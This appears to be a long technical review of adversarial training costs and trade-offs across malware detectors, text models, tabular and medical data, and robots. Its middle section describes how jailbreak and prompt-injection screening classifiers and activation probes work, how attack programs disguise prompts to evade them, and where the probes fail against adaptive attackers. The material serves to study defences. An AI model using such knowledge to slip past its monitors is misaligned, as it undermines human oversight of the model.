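The final loss in clean detection ranges from 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points. For the network trained on all three attacks it is 4.9 points, which means missing about 88 of every 1,000 malicious files, compared with 39 for the standard network. Most of the robustness came early. The first 10,000 batches of displacement training cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 21%, and the remaining 45,000 lowered it only to 14%. Clean detection recovered during those later batches, so a developer who stops early saves computing but gets a detector with lower clean detection.

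Training against weak attacks was surprisingly useful. Training on displacement examples made with one iteration, which took 28 seconds per example, reduced the success of the 200-iteration attack to 30%. Training on examples made with ten iterations, which took 101 seconds per example, reduced it to about 10%. Training on random edits of the same kind, which ignore the network's gradient, reduced it only to 78%.

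When the training examples included larger appended blocks, of up to 3% and 5% of the file size, clean detection fell from 96% to 17%. All three attacks then succeeded 94% of the time, including the replacement attack, which had fooled the standard network only 26% of the time. Lucas and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, which must be so high to keep false alarms at 0.1%, once the network can barely separate malware from harmless files, that attackers easily get below it.

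### Processor time, elapsed time and money

*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, a 2024 follow-up by most of the same team, estimates that this kind of training takes between 1 and 40 million CPU-seconds (12 to 463 days) per model. The most robust network, which was trained on all three attacks, needed about 15 million (174 days). Testing added an average of about 1.5 million seconds (17 days) per detector.

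The researchers estimated these CPU-seconds by multiplying the number of adversarial examples by the average time to make one. They made 55,000 batches of four examples, at slightly under 70 seconds per example, which comes to about 15 million seconds. A CPU-second here is one second of work by one of the programs that made the examples. The total excludes the time for updating the network's weights. The programs ran on ordinary processors without GPUs, and the researchers don't say how many cores each one used.

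Fifteen million seconds is about 4,170 hours. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) lists a price of $5.56 an hour for one H100 GPU on an Amazon cloud machine with 192 virtual processors. That machine has eight GPUs, so it rents for about $44.50 an hour, or 23 cents an hour per virtual processor.

| | Hours of one worker | At 23 cents an hour | At 5 cents an hour (assumed) |
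|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest model | 280 | $65 | $14 |
| Model trained on all three attacks | 4,170 | $970 | $210 |
| Most expensive model | 11,100 | $2,600 | $560 |
| Average testing per detector | 420 | $97 | $21 |

The 23-cent rate is probably too high, because most of the rent pays for GPUs that these attacks don't use. The 5-cent rate is a guess at the price of a machine without them. If a worker needs two virtual processors, all the figures double. Even so, training the best model would probably cost between a few hundred and two thousand dollars, which an antivirus company can afford.

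Split among 140 constantly busy workers, the 15 million seconds (174 days) of work would take about 30 hours. The actual runs took between one and ten days per pass through the data. The harder part is building and running a system of thirteen servers, and doing so again whenever the detector needs retraining on new malware.

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi write that this adversarial training typically takes 8 to 12 times as long as standard training, and attribute the figure to Lucas and colleagues, whose 2023 paper doesn't contain it. Their own experiment lists a tenfold overhead for adversarial training, but this is for classifying files, not for training, and their network reads 2,381 ready-made features instead of raw bytes. This overhead is also odd, since adversarial training doesn't make a network larger or slower to run.

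*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard MalConv training time that allows a rough check of the 12-fold figure. Training took 19.5 hours on one GPU machine with about 600,000 programs. The stopping rule implies at least six passes through the data, so each program took at most 0.02 seconds per pass. An adversarial example for the network trained on all three attacks took an average of 66 seconds of a worker's time, over 3,000 times as long. The hardware differs, but hardly by enough to reduce the multiple to 12. The 12-fold figure is more plausible for elapsed time, since one to ten days is 1.2 to 12 times 19.5 hours, but only for a developer with 140 workers.

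### GreedyBlock: training on files that don't run

Most of the time goes into keeping the program valid, so the 2024 paper drops that requirement. Its method, GreedyBlock, alters one file in each training batch:

1. The training program estimates how much each byte influences the network's answer and picks between one and five of the most influential blocks.
2. It overwrites these blocks with random bytes. Depending on the setting, they make up between 0.25% and 3% of the file.
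3. In up to ten gradient steps, it replaces those bytes with values that make the network more likely to be wrong.
4. The network trains on the altered file with its correct label, along with the unaltered files in the batch.

The altered file usually won't run, so the researchers call the method data augmentation, but it works much like adversarial training with a feature-space attack. GreedyBlock improves on their earlier method, Greedy, which scattered the altered bytes across the file and altered half of each batch. GreedyBlock also uses dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs and units during training so that the network can't depend on a few bytes.

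The researchers trained a network with each of 125 combinations of settings and saved it after one, two and three passes through the data, which gave 375 models. The table compares the most robust of these with the most robust model from each earlier method. Robust accuracy here is the share of the 100 test files that the network still detected under whichever attack worked best against it.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Clean detection at 0.1% false positives | Training time, million seconds |
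|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1% | 96% | – |
| Replacement | 6% | 96% | 29.5 |
| Displacement | 29% | 93% | 10.1 |
| Appending | 20% | 87% | 0.5 |
| All three attacks | 67% | 91% | 15.0 |
| Greedy | 21% | 76% | 0.2 |
| GreedyBlock | 83% | 96% | 0.9 |

*Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* summarises this as 54% more robustness, 7% better clean accuracy and 91% less computation on average. The first two figures are percentage points above the mean of all five earlier methods, several of which were weak. The 91% includes appending and Greedy, the two methods that were faster than GreedyBlock, although a footnote says they were left out of the speed comparison because they are not competitive in robustness. Without them, the saving would be about 95%. The fairest comparison is with training on all three attacks. GreedyBlock was 16 points more robust than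 that method and detected 5 points more unaltered malware, in 6% of the listed time.

However, the listed times measure different things. The times for the older methods are the total seconds that all the workers spent making examples. They leave out the weight updates, which favours those methods. The GreedyBlock times are elapsed time on a single server, based on when the program saved its progress. If that server kept 16 cores busy, the best GreedyBlock model used about as much processor time as the model trained on all three attacks. It took about 10.8 days, which is no faster in elapsed time than the 2023 runs, but it used one server instead of thirteen.

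The robustness figure is probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best of 375 models using the same 100 files on which they report its accuracy. With 100 files, an accuracy of 83% has a margin of error of about 7 points before allowing for that selection. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 16-point lead, but a fresh set of files would measure it more accurately.

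A smaller experiment with another raw-byte network, AvastNet, supports the main result. Its best GreedyBlock model had 96% clean detection and a robust accuracy of 88% in the results table, but 71% in the text. The AvastNet models trained on replacement or displacement had almost no robustness, because the appending attack defeated them. Training the GreedyBlock model took 3.2 million seconds, about half as long as displacement training, which is a much smaller time saving than for MalConv.

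Invalid training examples also worked well for Android detectors. Training on examples from JSMA, which edits the feature vector directly, gave the DREBIN network better all-round protection than training on either realizable attack. Apparently an example can be useful without being a working program, as long as it resembles what attackers do. GreedyBlock's contiguous blocks resemble the displaced and appended bytes in the test attacks, so an attack that spreads its changes differently might do better against the GreedyBlock model. But in tests, changing only the one to five most influential bytes never fooled it.

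### Predicting robustness without the slow attacks

Training many models to find a good one shifts computing time to testing. Based on the average time each attack takes per file, running seven attacks on 100 files takes about 238,000 seconds per model. Testing 375 models this way would take about 89 million seconds, six times the estimated training time for the best model of 2023. The actual testing took several months.

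The researchers therefore looked for quick measurements that predict how a model will do. These fall into three groups:

- how strongly and how smoothly the network's answer depends on individual bytes, calculated from gradients;
- the success rate of the appending attack, which takes only seconds per file;
- the network's detection rate on unaltered malware and the threshold it needs for 0.1% false positives.

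A linear regression, fitted to some models that have been through the full set of attacks, combines the most useful of these into a predicted robust accuracy. In one test, the researchers kept the 246 models with at least 80% clean detection. They attacked 49 of them, fitted the regression and ranked the other 197. The correlation between predicted and measured robustness was 0.91, and attacking only the top tenth of the ranking almost always found the best model. Attacking 69 models instead of 375 reduced the time from about 89 million seconds to about 16 million.

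The predictions can also save training time. In another test, the researchers used them to drop the less promising models after the first and second passes through the data, which cut the total from 375 passes to 219 and still produced an equally robust model. The correlation was 0.86 after one pass, 0.64 after two and 0.06 among the twelve models that remained at the end. The quick measurements can therefore weed out weak models but can't rank a handful of strong ones. The regression is also fitted to particular attacks, so a developer facing a new kind of attack would first have to run that attack on some models.

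### Newer attacks and detectors

Later work confirms that the result depends on which programs the developer alters for training. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied a Windows detector that adapts to new malware from a few labelled examples. The training examples came from MalGuise, an attack that rewrites the order in which parts of a program run without changing what the program does. Altering only the recent malware in the training data cut the attack's success rate from 13% to 5.1% with little effect on clean detection. Altering the older malware as well cut the success rate to 3.2%, but malware detection fell by 32% to 44% and the training overhead was 76.8-fold.

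The same study also trained detectors on PGD examples, which may not correspond to working programs. Training on these examples gave no protection against MalGuise, and training on MalGuise gave none against PGD. GreedyBlock's success with invalid files therefore does not extend to every feature-space attack.

A small loss of clean accuracy may be avoidable in some byte-level tasks. *RoMA* (2025) describes adversarial training for a classifier that attributes malware to its source. RoMA was more accurate than standard MalConv on unaltered files, while the competing adversarially trained models were less accurate. It also took the least time to train of the five adversarial methods. Its robustness tests relied mainly on PGD, so they provide little evidence about attacks that must keep the program working.

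A developer can also choose a different kind of detector. *EXE-Bench* ranks 30 Windows detectors on accuracy, speed, performance on newer files and robustness to attacks that insert or overwrite bytes. MalConv and boosted decision trees that use hand-designed features both had an F1 of 0.99 on unaltered files. Without adversarial training, MalConv scored 0.18 and the trees 0.80 on a robustness scale from 0 to 1. The trees took about 7 hours to train, nearly all of it spent extracting features. The benchmark didn't include the replacement or displacement attacks, so the trees might do worse against those. It also left out adversarially trained detectors, because training them would have taken too long and some of the attack code was unavailable or incomplete, so the ranking doesn't show whether GreedyBlock would close the gap between MalConv and the trees.

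Vendors keep the details of their products secret, but a raw-byte network would probably be only one layer of a commercial detector. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design as a check for known malware, then a model that examines the file, then one that monitors the program as it runs in isolation. Another layer may still catch malware that evades the network. If the network raises too many false alarms, more harmless programs go on to the last layer, which is the slowest, unless the product blocks them.

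## Evidence from text, tables, medical data and robots

Text, like a program file, consists of discrete symbols, so an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they could a pixel. Replacing a word may also change the sentence's meaning and therefore its correct label. Searching for a successful attack is also slow, because a 20-word sentence with ten plausible substitutes for each word has about 7 × 10²⁰ versions.

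Much adversarial training for text therefore attacks word embeddings. A language network first converts each token (a word or part of one) into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, and all later computation is continuous. BERT-base, a widely used network from 2018, uses 768 numbers per token, so a passage of 100 tokens becomes 76,800 numbers. Gradient steps can shift these numbers just as they shift pixel values. The shifted embeddings usually don't match any real word, so this is a feature-space attack.

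*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method. The training program takes several gradient steps on the embeddings of a batch, adds up the weight gradients from all the steps, and then updates the weights once. Zhu and colleagues used it only for fine-tuning, the short stage in which a network already trained on a large body of text learns a particular task. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the average score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large, a stronger network.

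These are scores on unaltered text, so adversarial training improved clean performance. One likely reason is that a small shift in an embedding doesn't change the text's meaning, so the label stays correct. Another may be that fine-tuning often involves far more weights than examples. Adversarial training also reduced clean error in Javanmard and colleagues' linear models in that situation. The GLUE scores don't measure resistance to an attacker who replaces whole words.

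Methods that need less computing may give the same benefit. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on judging the logic of an argument regardless of its content. With a small network, FreeLB and a simpler penalty on inconsistent predictions both scored 57.53. The team dropped FreeLB when it moved to a larger network, because the extra passes would have multiplied the training time.

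### Classifiers that screen language-model traffic

Robustness matters more when somebody has a reason to attack. Companies that run large language models use separate classifiers to screen requests and answers for dangerous content, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Some users try to get past these classifiers with jailbreaks, prompts written to get forbidden answers. When a classifier raises a false alarm, a harmless user gets a refusal. The classifier also requires computing for every conversation, in addition to the computing used to train it.

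*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applied the min-max problem to a related task, detecting prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or other document for a language model to follow. The detector prompts a language model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that comes next. If the secret word is missing from the output, the text probably contained an instruction. In the inner attack, the training program adjusts the hidden instructions so that they still work but the detector misses them. It then retrains the detector and repeats both steps.

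The false-positive rate was close to zero in every experiment, and the detector missed at most 7% of injections from nine existing attacks. The same design with an ordinary language model had false-positive rates of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of the injections produced by an optimiser. Some of the improvement may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the inner attack. Still, adversarial training did not cause many false alarms in this task. The results apply only to hidden instructions, not to adversarial examples in general.

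The increase in false alarms from adversarial training depends heavily on how the developer treats harmless inputs. In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a screening classifier against an attack program that disguises prompts. For each training prompt, the program tries disguises until the current classifier gets one wrong or the program runs out of attempts. The classifier then trains on the disguised and original prompts with equal weight. The program also disguises harmless prompts, and the table shows the results without this step.

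| Harmless prompts in training | False alarms on everyday questions | False alarms on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised and original | 1.2% | 20% |
| Original only | 18.5% | 41% |
| None | 41.8% | 75% |

A classifier trained with disguises only on harmful prompts apparently learns to treat the disguise as a sign of harm. The two reduced versions detected more harmful prompts, but only by refusing far more harmless ones. Attacking only the harmful half of the training data, as malware researchers often do, is therefore riskier for text, because harmless users also write long, oddly formatted or fictional prompts.

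The full method detected an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard, the classifier from which training started. It also had no more false alarms than Qwen3Guard on any of the eight harmless test sets, but the extra training data included harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals, so the inner attack may have contributed little to that result. The inner attack did improve detection, since training on a fixed set of attacks of the same size reached only 89.6%. When Qi and colleagues tested the final classifier on kinds of attack they had kept out of training, 26% of the attacks still succeeded.

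Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from real traffic. It trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic conversations, which a language model generates from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. The training data include attacks, but training does not search for new attacks against the current classifier, as min-max training does, so the figures reflect the effects of robust screening rather than of min-max training specifically. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, summarises Anthropic's evaluation of the first version. The classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the system by 23.7%. Anthropic based its computing estimates on the average length of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

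Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four Anthropic systems. The last column counts serious weaknesses that paid testers found.

| System | Added computing, relative to the first system | Production requests refused | Weaknesses per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
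| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Linear probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The last system adds very little computing. If the first system's overhead was about 23.7%, the last system's is 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's separate estimate of roughly 1%. The last system refuses about 0.05% of requests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% published in 2025, but they measured 0.073% for the older design, so most of the difference doesn't come from the new design. The robustness ranking is also uncertain, because the rates in the last three rows are based on two, five and one discovered weaknesses.

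### Probes on a model's internal activations

A probe is a small classifier whose inputs are a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. The protected model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A linear probe on all of them has about 188,000 inputs, more than an ImageNet photograph has, but needs about 377,000 floating-point operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

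More features helped Anthropic's probe, which let through about 1.4% of the attacks in a fixed test set when it read every layer and more when it read fewer. It raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. In the production system, the probe's score alone therefore determines only which exchanges need a closer look, about 5.5% of traffic. The system then classifies those exchanges by combining the probe's score with a larger classifier's.

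Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report similar savings at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell from ordinary security work. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted error rate in which false alarms on unrelated, harmless requests counted most. The best probes matched classifiers based on full language models on this error rate, at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost. Passing the uncertain 8% of requests to a language model lowered the error further, though the error bars were wide.

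Kramár and colleagues designed probes that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones. Including long documents in the training data would have increased the resources needed for training more than tenfold, because storing the activations for every token takes so much memory. However, the researchers say their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

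Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI, which develops the language model Beam, describe the newest of these probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. The probe has about 350,000 weights and keeps a running summary of the conversation. They trained it on over a million labelled passages, many of them from an automated attacker that tried to make language models misbehave. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. With 64 simultaneous users, output slowed by only 0.6%, but that figure excludes the additional GPU that ran the probe.

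A 5% false-alarm limit would be far too high for ordinary traffic, of which Anthropic's system refuses 0.05%. The figures are hard to compare, because Alfano and colleagues chose difficult harmless conversations and counted a whole conversation as flagged after a single alarm. When they replayed attacks that people had adapted to Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Those attackers weren't trying to evade the probe, so the test probably overstates how well the probe protects against attackers who know about it.

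None of these three teams describes an inner attack on the probe. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) did adversarially train probes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. They found that the probes gained robustness only by losing the information that had made them useful. The result is discouraging, but it concerns image attacks and a different task from screening.

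Even ordinary typing errors can mislead a probe. According to *Latent Undertow* (2026), training on text with errors left a gap of 3.7 percentage points between performance on clean and misspelled text. Adding a short fixed text after the user's message and reading the activations there reduced the original gap by 95%, to 0.6 points, which implies that it was about 12 points. For this harmless kind of change, choosing a better place to read the activations worked better than training on altered inputs.

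### Tables with linked columns

Banks, hospitals and security companies often store data in tables, with one row per case and one column per feature. The columns usually depend on each other. For example, in a table of web addresses, the length of the site name cannot exceed the length of the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must contain a slash. An attacker who changes one column must therefore adjust others, or the system may reject the row as invalid.

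Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, tested more than 200 neural networks on five such data sets. Their attack combines gradient steps that penalize broken constraints with a genetic search that keeps and recombines the most promising altered rows. The total change has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5. A standard network called TabTransformer caught 82.5% of phishing addresses under an attack that ignored the constraints, mostly because the altered rows were invalid. It caught only 8.9% under the attack that respected them.

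The clean accuracy column in the headline comparison of *TabularBench* gives the share of phishing addresses that a network catches. It leaves out false alarms on legitimate addresses, which makes adversarial training appear to reduce clean accuracy very little. An appendix gives the true accuracy. Because half of the addresses are phishing, the false-alarm rates in the next table can be calculated from it. Each cell shows the result of standard training, then adversarial training.

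| Network | Clean accuracy | False alarms | Phishing caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 94.0% → 93.1% | 5.7% → 7.9% | 8.9% → 56.7% |
| RLN | 94.5% → 93.3% | 5.6% → 8.7% | 10.8% → 56.2% |
| VIME | 92.8% → 92.5% | 7.1% → 8.4% | 49.5% → 69.8% |
| STG | 92.0% → 86.2% | 9.4% → 21.9% | 58.0% → 90.0% |
| TabNet | 94.6% → 70.0% | 4.5% → 59.4% | 11.0% → 91.8% |

TabNet labels most legitimate addresses as phishing, which makes phishing easy to catch. This is why it looks like the most robust network and why its headline clean score rises from 93.4% to 99.5%. The first three networks gained 20 to 48 points under attack and lost at most about one point of clean accuracy. That is much better than on image benchmarks, although the inputs have only 63 features.

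Adversarial training did not visibly reduce performance on clean data in one case with more features. On a table of network traffic with 756 columns, VIME detected 95.1% of malicious connections both before and after adversarial training, and 99.7% of its alarms were correct both times. Under attack, it detected 40.8% with standard training and 94.0% with adversarial training. On the same data, TabNet detected only 0.2% of malicious connections after adversarial training, even without an attack.

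Only the malware table is truly high-dimensional, with 24,222 features for 17,584 programs. It provides little evidence about adversarial training because standard networks already caught 93% to 97% of the malware under attack, which left almost no room for improvement. Simonetto and colleagues point out that every constraint involves most of the features, which makes valid changes hard to find. Other attacks defeat standard malware detectors almost completely, so the high detection rates here probably reflect a weak attack more than strong networks.

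*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) extends this work to TabPFN and TabICL, two large networks that read labelled rows as part of their input instead of being retrained for each table. It uses three of the same tables, with 28, 63 and 186 features, so it doesn't cover very wide tables either. The networks accept at most 10,000 labelled rows. Training time is poorly documented for tabular networks, and there seems to be no good measurement of how it grows with the number of columns.

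### Intensive-care records

*TabularBench* includes a medical table with 186 features for 91,713 intensive-care patients, 8.6% of whom died. The network predicts whether each patient will survive, and the attack alters the records of patients who died to make the network predict survival. Adversarial training lowered TabTransformer's clean accuracy from 81.0% to 79.4% but raised the share of deaths it predicted under attack from 45.9% to 65.1%.

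Accuracy is as misleading here as it is for rare malware. Adversarial training raised STG's accuracy from 78.2% to 87.5%, but only because the model predicted fewer deaths. The share of patients who died that it correctly identified fell from 77.6% to 62.7% without an attack, and from 50.3% to 45.2% under attack.

It is also unclear who would attack a hospital's survival predictions. The test is better seen as a measure of how much small errors in the records could distort the predictions in the worst case. Random errors would do much less damage.

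These records have almost 500 patients per feature, so they don't show what happens in gene-expression or signal studies, which can have thousands of measurements for a few hundred patients. The wheat experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is much closer to that situation, but plant genetics is at best indirect evidence about patients.

### Robots

A robot acts on its classifier's output, so losing even one percentage point of accuracy can cause a collision. A 2021 study found that adversarial training made robots perform worse overall. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested whether newer methods had changed that. They trained 456 models for three tasks. They tried larger networks, vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), smoother activation functions, different training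 settings and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also disturbs the network's weights during training.

In the driving task, a network steers a car using camera images of 160×48 pixels, or 23,040 features. Lechner and colleagues trained models with budgets from 0 to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, with multi-step FGSM as the inner attack. They then had each model drive 400 times in a simulator, 100 each in summer, in autumn, in winter and at night, and counted how often the car left the road. Nobody attacked the images during these drives, so the crashes measure only the harm from adversarial training.

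Most standard models completed all 200 summer and winter drives without a crash. No model drove safely with large training budgets, though the larger network and the vision transformer performed better. The training data contained no autumn or night scenes, and adversarial training made driving in those conditions much worse, especially in autumn. Standard training gave the best results across all four conditions. Counting correctly classified images would not have shown this, because a small steering error changes the next camera image and can lead to further errors.

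The second task is to recognise hand gestures that switch a mobile robot's mode. The problem is truly high-dimensional, with 196,608 features per image and only 2,029 images for training and validation. The researchers started from networks pretrained on other images. They measured clean accuracy on 459 newly recorded images, and robust accuracy with a budget of 8 on the original validation images.

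| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 24 million weights | Standard | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial, ε = 4 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small, 22 million weights | Standard | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Small | Adversarial, ε = 4, with AWP | 85.5% | 58.3% |
| ViT-Large, 304 million weights | Standard | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | Adversarial, ε = 8, with AWP | 88.9% | 89.7% |

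Robust accuracy can exceed clean accuracy in this table because the new images are harder than the validation images. The last row is an exception to the usual loss of clean accuracy, as ViT-Large gained 3 points of clean accuracy and 69 points of robust accuracy with adversarial training and AWP. However, the clean gain is within the variation between the five runs, and the best standard model, ViT-Small, is still 5.2 points more accurate.

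Several other adversarially trained networks failed completely. ResNet-101 had about 42% clean and 44% robust accuracy with budgets of 4 and 8. These are almost exactly the shares of "idle" images in the two test sets, so the network probably labelled every image "idle", and its robust accuracy isn't evidence that it recognised any gestures under attack.

A theorem that Lechner and colleagues cite may help explain why the largest network did best. A network needs roughly n × d weights to fit n training examples with d features each and still change its answers smoothly between them. For 1,826 training images with 196,608 features each, that is about 359 million weights. ViT-Large has close to that many, while the next largest network, ViT-Base, has only 86 million. But the networks differ in more than size, so the experiment is weak evidence for the theorem.

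In the third task, navigation, the network takes 541 distance readings from the robot's laser scanner and chooses one of seven movements. The researchers used safety-domain training, which replaces the inner attack with a calculation that covers every input in a chosen set. They aimed to prove that the robot will never drive forwards when the readings show an obstacle ahead. Training took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 20.

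The largest network had 85.2% accuracy with standard training, 78.7% with the weakest guarantee and 53.9% with the strictest. Earlier trials on a physical robot suggested that the robot needs more than 80% accuracy to work acceptably, and no network with a guarantee reached that. Making the network wider recovered only a few points. However, the network with the weakest guarantee was only 1.3 points below the threshold, and a guarantee proves robustness, which a high robust accuracy does not.

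Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the improvements by an order of magnitude. The driving results suggest that adversarial training was a net loss, at least when nobody attacks the car. The conclusion is too sweeping for gesture recognition, where ViT-Large lost 5.2 points compared with the best standard model and gained almost 89 points under attack. By the break-even rule, that would be worthwhile if more than about 6% of images were attacked. Few robots face attacks that often, but an operator might accept the lower accuracy if a successful attack could injure someone.

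### Use in production

There seems to be no reliable count of how many deployed classifiers use adversarial training. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) and found that the number of defences an organisation used depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target. Choosing defences this way is sensible if they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, but the survey covers defences in general, not adversarial training specifically.

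Many organisations also have no control over how their models learn. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews at 28 organisations. Ten relied on machine-learning services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and only two built their systems from scratch. A customer who rents a finished model cannot add adversarial examples to its training. The sample was small and may not be representative, and the interviews took place before language models became common products.

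Companies that screen language-model traffic expect attacks, but their published methods focus mostly on reducing the computation needed for each request. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use probes to decide which requests need a more computationally intensive check, and OpenAI, according to *Exstill*, uses small, fast classifiers for the same purpose. Google DeepMind used its automatically generated attacks only for testing, not for training. Cunningham and colleagues list training data from automated attacks as a possible future improvement, so as of January 2026 Anthropic apparently did not yet use a full adversarial training loop for these classifiers.

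## Proofs and experiments in which adversarial training does harm

In most of the experiments so far, adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool but somewhat reduced its clean accuracy. In some conditions it makes a classifier easier to fool, or makes it look far more robust than it is. It can also make a classifier perform much worse on some classes than on others, and reveal whose data was in the training set.

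### Too few training examples

*Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) proves that adversarial training can lower robust accuracy, even against the attack used in training. In the paper's model, one signal feature equals +s for one class and −s for the other. The other d − 1 features are noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker can change only the signal feature, by at most ε < s. A classifier that uses only this feature is always right, even under attack, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle.

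The classifier has to find that feature from n examples, however, and n is smaller than the number of noise features. Some weighted combination of the noise features then also separates the training examples perfectly, by chance, with a margin of roughly √(d/n). Logistic regression, if trained long enough, settles on the boundary with the largest margin. This boundary gives weight to the signal and to the chance combination in proportion to how well each separates the training data. Adversarial training moves every example towards the boundary, which reduces the apparent strength of the signal from s to s − ε and leaves the noise as it was. The classifier therefore relies less on the only feature that matters. Its robust accuracy is approximately

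> Φ( (s − ε_train)(s − ε_test) / √(d/n) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The table applies this to 10,000 features with s = 6 and a test budget of 4.

| Training examples | Robust accuracy, standard training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training with ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 61% |
| 200 | 95.5% | 71% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The loss is largest at intermediate sample sizes. With very few examples, standard training also fails to find the signal. As the number of examples grows, the noise features separate the training data less well, so both methods have to use the signal.

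The proof assumes a directed attack, one that removes information about the true class. It also covers attacks with a small limit on the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm), because the most effective such attack changes only the signal feature. Ordinary ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on images mostly exploit other features, and Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training improved robust accuracy against these attacks even with few examples.

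Their main image experiment used Waterbirds, which contains pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. The attack brightened or darkened only the bird. With 20 training images of 256×256 pixels, a network pretrained on ImageNet had a robust error of 29.1% after standard training and 33.5% after adversarial training, although both runs used early stopping, which normally limits overfitting. The adversarially trained network was slightly less likely to change its answer under attack, but it made many more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training did better than standard training when there were more images, and 50 were enough for this when the attack blurred the bird.

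The same thing happened on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could black out a 2×2 square and the training set was small. With 500 images, a more thorough inner attack lowered robust accuracy, contrary to the usual advice. It also happened with logistic regression on 300 pictures of hand gestures, each with 40,000 pixels. This case is the closest to the theorem, with about 133 times as many features as training examples.

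The tests so far seem to use only images and simulated data. Wheat genetics data has suitable dimensions, with 109 features per plant, but no attacker. An attack that only adds harmless features to malware isn't directed, because it leaves the evidence of malice in place. Disguising the suspicious strings would be a directed attack, and a developer with a few hundred samples of a new malware family should be wary of adversarial training against it.

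Collecting more data is one remedy, although the amount needed can be impractical. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct a problem in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. On data sets such as CIFAR-10, they found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives an earlier example where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because data is limited. The training problem is convex, so poor optimisation can't be the cause.

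More data can also do harm in theory. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that adding training examples whose signal is weaker than the attack budget raises clean accuracy on similar test examples and lowers robust accuracy. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) studies models that fit every training value exactly. As examples accumulate, the fitted function becomes spikier, so a small change to the input can move the prediction further. Extra dimensions can reduce this problem because they leave more room between the examples.

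### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training saves most of the time PGD training takes, but the network's robustness can vanish within a few minutes. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM had 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy under PGD. Stopping the run before the collapse gave 71.14% clean accuracy and 38.86% robust accuracy.

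Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a collapse in robustness by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the one-step training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 before the collapse to 0.00 afterwards. The training attack had stopped finding damaging changes, so the network was in effect learning from harmless inputs.

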